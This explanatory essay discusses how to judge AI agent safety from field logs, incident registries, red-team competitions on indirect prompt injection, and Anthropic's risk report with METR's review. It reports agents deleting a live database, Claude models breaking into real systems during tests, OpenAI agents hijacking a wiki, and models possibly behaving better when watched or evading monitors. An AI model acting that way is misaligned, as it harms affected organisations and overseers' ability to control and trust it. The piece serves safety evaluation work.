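If one company's log contains too few attacks, evaluators could pool reports from many companies. In *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) compiled 487 records of agent failures and vulnerabilities that became public between 2022 and September 2026. They searched 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, security advisories, court records and the press, and merged 115 duplicates. Each record has a source and a supporting quotation.

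Nobody can calculate a failure rate from the registry, because the numbers of agent sessions and unreported failures are unknown. The registry has 92 records of failures with no attacker, including one in which a coding agent on Replit reportedly deleted a live database. Those recorded failures would come to about 1 in 11 million sessions if agents had run a billion sessions, or 1 in 11 billion if they had run a trillion. The records also differ in size, since an attack campaign with thousands of victims counts as one record.

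In 336 of the registry's records, a generative AI system itself took the action, and 81 of these (24%) involved real harm. That share depends on which kinds of incident get recorded, so it doesn't show that a quarter of agent failures cause harm. Across the whole registry, demonstrations by researchers and vulnerabilities reported to vendors account for 285 records but only five cases of real harm, while attacks in the wild and failures without an attacker account for the other 202 records and 179 cases of real harm. If researchers published another 336 harmless demonstrations, the 24% would fall to 12% without any agent becoming safer. Removing the records from the ten websites that supplied the most raises the share from 24% to 40%.

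The registry is more useful for finding gaps in tests. Kumar and colleagues compared it with InjecAgent, a benchmark of indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that the agent reads. InjecAgent combines 17 user tools with 62 attacker cases, making 1,054 test cases. Kumar and colleagues matched the tools to the registry's twelve attack surfaces, which are the kinds of system or component involved in an incident.

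| Attack surface | InjecAgent cases |
|---|---|
| Enterprise assistants | 434 |
| Browser agents | 434 |
| Coding agents | 186 |
| The other nine surfaces | 0 |

The other nine include agents that operate a computer's screen, agent memory stores, and multi-agent systems. More cases of the same kind would therefore make the results more precise but wouldn't broaden what the benchmark covers. Every case also involves an attacker, so the benchmark doesn't test for the 92 failures that had no attacker, 87 of which caused real harm.

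The matching requires some judgment because all of InjecAgent's cases run in one generic test system. The registry also has limitations. The search was in English, one independent security researcher's site supplied more records than any other source, and the employer of Kumar and colleagues sells agent-security products. These limitations would matter a great deal to someone comparing vendors, though they matter little to someone looking for test ideas.

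### Customers who push back

A fixed test set can hide differences between agents if few of its simulated customers are hostile. Kirgis and colleagues had a language model search the τ-Bench Airline transcripts for cases where a customer had talked the agent into an improper credit, refund or upgrade. The search revealed the fourfold gap between two similarly reliable agents.

Two agents can have similar average scores even if one gives in to pressure far more often, because few customers apply pressure. Suppose each agent mishandles 2% of ordinary requests. When a customer presses for an exception, the first agent gives in 5% of the time and the second 20%. If 1% of customers press, the overall error rates are 2.03% and 2.18%, a difference few tests could detect. If customers learn that pressing can work and half of them do it, the rates are 3.5% and 11%.

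The benchmark can't show which of these mixes is realistic, because its logs come from simulated customers. It may also understate how often a determined customer would succeed. *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents* (2025) compared τ-Bench's ordinary simulated customer with an attacker designed to reason about the company's policy, and the attacker succeeded far more often. Agents often failed under attack even when the rule was simply to authenticate the user before any sensitive action, a rule the refund agent must also follow.

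### What paid attackers achieved

Red-teaming means hiring or inviting people to attack a system so that its developers can find weaknesses before real attackers do. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran a three-week public red-teaming competition with $40,000 in prizes. The 464 participants attacked 13 models in 41 scenarios covering tool use, coding and computer use. An attack succeeded only if the agent took a specific harmful action and, in most scenarios, showed no sign of it in its final reply.

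Attackers succeeded in 8,648 of 271,588 attempts, or 3.2%. By model, the rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both models have since been superseded, so the gap between them matters less than the effect of repeated attempts. With 100 independent attempts at those rates, the chance of at least one success would be about 39% for Claude Opus 4.5 and over 99.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which would shrink the 17-fold difference per attempt to about 2.5-fold.

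The success rate also depends on which attempts are counted. Participants could try an attack, read the reply, and ask for a formal judgment only if it looked promising. They requested judgments on 67,634 attempts, and 12.8% of those succeeded. A real attacker spends effort on every attempt, so the 3.2% rate over all attempts is a better guide to how much effort an attack takes. But successes kept accumulating at a roughly constant rate throughout the competition, so the participants gave no sign of running out of attacks that worked.

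Field logs can also mislabel attacks, because the attacker has to hide them. If the shop labels a session as harmful only when the customer complains, a successful attack that nobody notices counts as a safe session. Giving that session more weight makes the agent look safer.

Dziemian and colleagues describe their results as an upper bound on vulnerability to single-turn attacks, and say the results don't measure how often attacks happen in the real world. Participants in the competition could read the conversation before attacking and knew exactly which action to aim for. Real attackers often wouldn't have these advantages, which is a good reason to expect lower success rates outside the competition. The results aren't a strict upper bound, though, because someone with more time or more to gain might find a better attack. The competition also didn't test attacks that develop over several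 turns.

An earlier and larger competition shows that a low success rate per attempt can offer little reassurance. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a month in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models in 44 scenarios. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, or about 3.4%, but every model failed repeatedly on every harmful behaviour that the organisers had set as a target.

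The organisers then built a benchmark from successful attacks and ran it on 19 models. With one attack per behaviour, models violated their policies on 20% to 60% of behaviours. With ten, the rate approached 100% for most models. These figures are much higher than 3.4% partly because the benchmark contains only attacks that had already worked on some model. The attacks also worked on two models that had not taken part.

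Developers should therefore run old attacks against a candidate, even though the results don't predict its harm rate. A successful attack proves that the candidate has a weakness, while a failed one shows only that the candidate resists that attack. Dziemian and colleagues point to defences with a reported attack success rate of 0% on fixed tests, which rose once attackers adapted to them.

### Reporting both kinds of result

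Suppose the shop hires a red team that makes 10,000 attempts and succeeds in 300. If it pools these with its 100,000 logged sessions, which include five harmful refunds, the combined harm rate is 0.28%. If it instead pays for 20,000 attempts and 600 succeed, the combined rate is 0.50%. The agent is the same in both cases, and the rate is higher only because the shop paid for more testing.

It is better to report the two results side by side, each with the conditions that produced it.

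| | Field record | Red-team exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Source of inputs | Whatever customers happened to send | Attackers who could see the agent's replies |
| Main result | 5 harmful refunds in 100,000 sessions | 300 successes in 10,000 attempts |
| Other results to give | Money lost, and the uncertainty from small counts | Share of harmful goals reached at least once, and tries before the first success |
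| Conditions to state | Agent version, dates, filters, and how the shop detects harm | Agent version, time, pay, the attackers' knowledge and access, and whether they could adapt |
| Meaning of zero harm | An upper bound, if future requests resemble past ones | These attackers found nothing in the time they had |

The rule of three doesn't apply when a red team finds nothing, because the rule requires a random sample of future sessions and the team tries only the attacks it thinks of.

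The shop can still combine the results in a scenario if it states the assumed number of attacks. If real attackers did as well as the red team, 100 attempts a month would add about three harmful refunds to the usual five, and 10,000 attempts would add about 300. Neither the log nor the red team shows how many attempts to expect. But the shop can limit the damage at any volume, for example by capping the number of refunds the agent can pay in a day without human approval.

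## Arguing from a field record that an agent is safe

Developers often defend an agent by pointing to its record: it has served many customers, and nothing terrible has happened. Engineers call this a proven-in-use argument. Suppose the refund shop defines serious harm as paying more than $10,000 to the wrong person, and this hasn't happened in 100,000 sessions. To conclude that it is unlikely to happen next year, the shop needs six premises:

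1. The agent ran 100,000 sessions without serious harm.
2. If serious harm had happened, the shop would have recorded and recognised it.
3. The sessions are independent of one another.
4. Future use will resemble past use.
5. The next version will behave like this one.
6. Nobody will adapt to the agent.

If all six hold, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 3 serious harms in 100,000 sessions.

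### Counting the sessions

The count is the easiest premise to defend because it is an observation about real customers. But a session is evidence about a harm only if the agent could have caused that harm in it. Suppose only 2,000 of the sessions involved claims above $10,000, and serious harm was impossible in the other 98,000. The upper bound for those 2,000 sessions is 3 in 2,000, or 0.15%. The shop needs this higher figure if it plans to give the agent more large claims.

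The choice of sessions can greatly change the measured rate of incidents. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes two searches for such cases. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. After finding a fourth elsewhere, it searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no others as severe.

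Dividing incidents by transcripts gives 1 in 47,000 for the first search and 1 in 120 million for the second. Neither figure measures how often Claude attacks real systems when it has the chance, because the first search missed some transcripts with internet access and the second included a huge number without it. The shop can avoid this problem by reporting the number of sessions in which the agent could have caused the harm. It should also define serious harm before looking at the log, so nobody can adjust the definition to exclude an awkward case.

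### Whether anyone would have noticed

Serious harm is harder to overlook than a rude reply. Someone who loses $10,000 will probably complain, and the shop's accounts won't balance. But the victim may notice the harm without anyone connecting it to the agent. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), OpenAI's staff didn't realise that their models had broken out of a test for a second time until the AI platform Hugging Face announced that unknown AI models had hacked it.

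Safeguards can also fail unnoticed. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes an eleven-month gap in one of Anthropic's classifiers that the company had missed earlier. Even a known incident may be larger than it first appears. OpenAI and Anthropic both later said that their incidents had gone further than they first reported, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*.

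If the shop would recognise only a share $s$ of serious harms, a clean record of $N$ sessions gives the upper bound

$$
p\lesssim\frac{3}{sN}
$$

If the shop would recognise one in five, the bound rises from 3 to 15 in 100,000. The shop can't calculate a bound without some estimate of $s$.

The shop can estimate $s$ by planting realistic harmful sessions in the log without telling the reviewers. If the reviewers find all 59 planted cases, the shop can be 95% confident that they would recognise at least 95% of similar cases. Anthropic's larger search found all four known incidents again, but four successes out of four are consistent with a detection rate as low as 47%. It was also an easy test, since Anthropic already knew what those incidents looked like.

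Kirgis and colleagues recommend designing searches for rare events, such as a coding agent deleting a database, to miss as few cases as possible. False alarms matter less because people can check the few suspected cases by hand. Planting cases in the record can test such a search, but only for the kinds of harm that evaluators have thought of.

### One model in every session

Every session runs the same model with the same prompt and tools, so an event that triggers a flaw in one session can trigger it in all of them. Sessions may therefore not be independent, even though customers don't know one another and the agent starts each session with no memory of the last.

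Suppose the identity-check service goes down and returns an error message the shop has never seen. If 500 human clerks handled the claims, most might wait and a few might pay. Their decisions would give a good estimate of how often clerks wrongly pay. A single agent may interpret the error the same way every time, in which case it would wait in all 500 sessions or pay in all 500. The shop would then have 500 records but little more than one observation of what its agent does in an outage.

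Statisticians measure this overlap with the correlation $\rho$ between the outcomes of two sessions. If every pair has the same correlation, the effective number of sessions for measuring a failure rate is

$$
N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}
$$

Even when the correlation between sessions is only $\rho=0.001$, 100,000 sessions provide about as much information as 990 independent ones. Ten million provide only slightly more, because the effective sample size $N_{\text{eff}}$ cannot exceed $1/\rho$, or 1,000.

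An agent with a clean record can still have an even bigger problem if the event that triggers it hasn't happened yet. During an outage, for example, the agent could pay every large claim that arrives before someone stops it. Suppose the log covers twelve months without an outage. The shop then has only twelve monthly observations for estimating how often outages occur, however many customers it served. If months are independent, a 22% chance of an outage each month would still produce a year without one 5% of the time.

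Incidents can share a cause too. Anthropic's four break-ins all happened in tests built by one evaluation partner, Irregular. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that a social network company also blamed Irregular for giving its model internet access during testing. Irregular says it has resolved the problems. These incidents are much weaker evidence about how often tests go wrong than the same number of unrelated mistakes.

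The shop can correct the independence assumption by counting the things that vary separately, such as months, tool versions and types of customer account, and basing its uncertainty estimate on those counts. It can also create shared events on purpose. For example, it could switch off the identity check in a test copy of the system and quickly see what the agent does during an outage, even if the log contains none.

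### Changes in use, models and opponents

Requests often change little from one week to the next, and in the one upgrade where Williams and colleagues measured the effect, old conversations added only a small error to OpenAI's forecasts. But a good record can change how people use an agent. After a clean year, the shop might raise the refund limit, drop its human reviewer and let the agent pay suppliers, although the agent earned its record under none of these conditions. OpenAI also lists new tools, major product changes, world events and seasonal shifts as reasons past traffic may not match future use. The shop can limit its claim to the conditions in the log, extend the agent's access in steps, and start a new count at each step.

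It is also reasonable to expect a new model to resemble the last one, since the same company usually trains both with similar methods. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives some support for this. It attributes the break-ins to poor operational security, motivated reasoning by the models, and their willingness to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had described both of these model faults in earlier models, but they led to break-ins only when the models had a real connection to the internet. Similar behaviour can therefore cause much more harm when a new version has more access or skill. The behaviour may also change, as with the refund candidate that skips the identity check 100 times as often. Each new version needs its own replay or limited rollout before the old record can count in its favour.

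The assumption that attackers won't adapt is most plausible for an agent with tight spending limits, because they have little to gain from exploiting it. For other agents, a low average harm rate puts no useful limit on worst-case risk, so a shop that uses one needs a red team and a cap on losses.

The agent might also behave better when it believes someone is watching. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. Its main disagreement was that the model's awareness of being evaluated might have weakened the alignment assessment. Field records have an advantage here because real sessions aren't tests, but they lose it if the model can tell which sessions the developer monitors. To check, the developer could secretly monitor a random sample of sessions that the model has reason to think are unmonitored.

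### Aircraft software and self-driving cars

Decades ago, engineers debated whether a field record could show that aircraft software was safe. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered systems allowed to fail at most about once in a billion hours. Even a single run of a billion hours would take 114,000 years, and 1,000 copies running in parallel would need 114 years.

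One proposed solution was to have separate teams write the same program and let the versions vote. If two versions each fail once in 100,000 hours and their failures are independent, they will rarely fail together. Butler and Finelli replied that nobody can assume this independence, and that demonstrating it would take as much testing as demonstrating the system's reliability directly. Knight and Leveson (1986) had already tested the assumption by running 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict, so thousands of copies of one model certainly can too.

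Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, asked what a clean record implies about the future. If a system has run for time $t$ without failure, and the evaluator began with no view about its failure rate, the chance that it runs for a further time $u$ without failure is

$$
P(\text{no failure in the next }u)=\frac{t}{t+u}
$$

If we assume that every possible failure rate is equally plausible at the start, a shop's agent that has completed 100,000 sessions without a failure has a 50% chance of completing another 100,000 without one. If the shop expands and the agent handles ten million more sessions instead, the chance that it completes them all without a failure is 1%.

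The main reply is that engineers rarely start from ignorance, since they may have proofs, design reviews or experience with similar systems. Littlewood and Strigini accepted that combining such evidence helps, but thought it still couldn't support claims as strong as one failure in a billion hours.

Later work found a case where prior evidence helps a great deal. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software Fault-Freeness and Reliability Predictions*, start from the probability $\theta$ that a program has no relevant fault at all. If $\theta$ is 50%, a clean record of 100,000 sessions has at least an 83% chance of continuing for another 100,000, even under the least favourable assumption about the failure rate if there is a fault. The chance is 50% when starting from ignorance.

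Such a prior is hard to justify for a language model, which may respond badly to an input nobody has tried. It is much easier to justify for simple software around the model. For example, engineers can inspect the refund tool's code and become fairly confident that it can't pay more than $100. The shop's best evidence against a $10,000 loss may therefore be a few lines of that code, with the clean record as support.

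The debate returned with self-driving cars. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) started from the U.S. death rate for human driving, 1.09 per 100 million miles. They calculated how long a fleet of 100 self-driving cars, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour, would need to establish different claims about its safety.

| Claim, with 95% confidence | Miles needed | Time for 100 cars |
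|---|---|---|
| Death rate no higher than for human drivers, if nobody dies | 275 million | 12.5 years |
| Death rate known to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 400 years |
| Injury rate no higher than for human drivers, if nobody is injured | 3.9 million | 2 months |

A practical response to the problem in the last row is to measure more common harms. Kusano and colleagues (2025) at the self-driving company Waymo compared 56.7 million driverless miles with human benchmarks and found large reductions in several kinds of injury crash. Average human drivers would cause only about 0.6 deaths over that distance, so the data couldn't establish the death rate. The result is reassuring about deaths only if injuries and deaths have similar causes. That may be a reasonable assumption for cars, where a slightly faster collision can turn an injury into a death. It is less obvious for agents, since wrong answers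 and deleted databases may have few causes in common.

Another reply is that waiting also does harm. Kalra and Groves (2017), in *The Enemy of Good*, modelled the introduction of self-driving cars and found that releasing them when they were slightly safer than people usually saved more lives than waiting until they were nearly perfect. Their argument is about how much proof to demand, and it still requires some evidence that the new system is already better. It also works best when the worst failure is small compared with the total benefit, as with a flawed car that kills a few people at a time. A flaw in a widely used agent could affect many organisations at once.

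Unlike test cars, a popular agent can collect millions of sessions in a day, so the size of $N$ is seldom the main obstacle. Detection, correlation and change are harder problems, and more sessions of the same kind do little to solve them.

### Anthropic's risk report and METR's review

AI companies now use parts of this argument to assess risks far larger than a bad refund. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, examines whether a misaligned model could use its access inside an organisation to tamper with important systems or decisions. It covers Claude Mythos 5 and a more capable internal model, Model 2. Anthropic rated the risk as low. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), the rating was very low in February, and Anthropic raised it because of the recent break-ins.

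The field record is only one part of Anthropic's case. One of its claims is that experience with earlier models makes unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment unlikely in the new ones. The reasoning has three steps:

1. Earlier models had similar training, so the new ones probably behave similarly.
2. Models are unlikely to be able to undermine oversight without being noticed, so Anthropic would have seen severe, pervasive misalignment in the earlier ones.
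3. It saw none.

Anthropic supports this with experiments on deliberately misaligned models, arguments about training, and a direct alignment assessment. It also acknowledges that covert abilities may be stronger than it believes and that behaviour might change suddenly with scale. The first limitation concerns the premise about detection, and the second concerns the premise about the next version.

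Another part of the case is that a model trying to cause reversible harm would probably make several attempts, and that monitoring would catch at least one. If the model makes ten independent attempts and the monitor has a 50% chance of catching each, it misses all ten only about once in 1,000 times. But all ten come from the same model and may use the same trick. If they do, and there is a 10% chance that the monitor can't recognise that trick, the chance of missing every attempt is at least 10%, however many attempts the model makes.

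METR published its assessment in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities rather than on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples withheld from the public version made them think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

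The reason for judging an agent safe matters as much as the judgment. A model too weak to carry out a complex sabotage plan will leave a clean record whether or not it is willing to try. That record is evidence about the model's ability and gives little assurance about a more capable successor. A safety argument based on limited capability needs new capability tests for every new model, and it no longer holds once those tests show that a model could carry out such a plan.

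METR's review also has limits. Jurkovic and colleagues call it relatively lightweight and based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, without examining the underlying records. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but removed nothing. Anthropic's feedback led to minor changes in wording and method but did not change METR's conclusions.

Better access to data doesn't by itself resolve a dispute about where a threshold lies. Anthropic gave METR much more non-public data for a later review of a different part of the report, on automated AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

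In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but writes in a personal capacity, argues that checking companies' claims is premature because the claims are too imprecise to verify or disprove. Cotra asks companies and outside investigators to publish far more of the underlying evidence. For a field record, that could include the number of sessions in which the harm was possible, the search method, and the share of planted harms that the search found. Outsiders could then calculate a bound on the risk instead of judging whether it is fair to call it "low".

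### OpenAI's 19 incidents

By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (2026). Like the Agent Incident Registry, this record lacks a count of sessions, so it can't be used to calculate a failure rate. It also can't show whether OpenAI's agents are more dangerous than a competitor's or whether the problem is getting worse. The cluster in May and June could be due to worse agents, more agents or a more thorough search of those months.

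The list is also incomplete. Agents hijacked a German wiki forum and reportedly made more than 15,000 edits, but OpenAI chose not to disclose this because it was similar to cases it had already shared. In Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, the company acknowledges that it needs standards for sharing such incidents. Leaving out similar cases makes sense in a list of lessons, but the list can't be used to measure how often failures happen because it omits repeated ones.

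It is also unclear what counts as one incident. The 15,000 edits could be one incident or thousands. Outside researchers said that OpenAI's agents had reached at least 12 more websites (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*). Depending on how OpenAI groups its cases, that could add 12 incidents or none.

Even so, the 19 cases are valuable evidence. One confirmed case refutes a claim that an agent can't do something. Several cases can reveal a shared cause, and each can become a test for the next model. A case that an outsider found first also exposes a gap in the company's monitoring. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* grades cases partly by how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop them, which is useful even without a session count. METR warns that there may be much worse incidents that companies didn't catch or report.

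If OpenAI published the number of comparable sessions, and all 19 cases came from those sessions, dividing 19 by the number of sessions would give a minimum rate for the period. From chance alone, the expected number of such cases could be anywhere from about 11 to 30. Undisclosed and undetected cases could add far more uncertainty, and reducing it would require knowing how OpenAI searched for cases and chose which ones to publish.

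### Which study can answer which question

A developer can often avoid these disputes by settling on the question before choosing the study design. The table matches each question with the least demanding design that can answer it. The five designs are a passive log (ordinary records, used as they are), a weighted log, replay, a randomised rollout (a live A/B test) and a red team. Every design is limited in what it can show about rare events. OpenAI, for example, doesn't expect its replay method to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages.

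| Safety question | Weakest design that can answer it | What the answer still depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Has the deployed agent ever caused this harm? | Passive log, if the answer is yes | A confirmed case; finding none doesn't prove that there were none |
| How often did the deployed agent cause it? | Passive log | A tested detection rate, and a count of sessions where the harm was possible |
| How often would the same agent cause it if familiar requests became more or less common? | Weighted log | Enough harmful cases among the requests that will grow |
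| How much harm would a candidate cause by taking a logged action more often? | Weighted log | Known propensities, no hidden reasons for the old choices, and enough harmful cases |
| What would a candidate do next in situations that users already bring? | Replay | Realistic tools, and a grader that recognises the failure |
| How much harm would a candidate cause through actions the old agent never took? | Randomised rollout | A cap on losses, and enough time for harm to come to light |
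| Is the candidate safer than the deployed agent in current use? | Randomised rollout | Enough sessions to compare rare harms, and a check for shared causes |
| Can an attacker make the agent cause this harm? | Red team, if the answer is yes | The attackers' skill, time and access; failure to break the agent doesn't prove that nobody can |
| Will a harm too rare for any of these studies stay rare? | None of the five | A limit that makes the harm impossible, or strong evidence about how it would arise |
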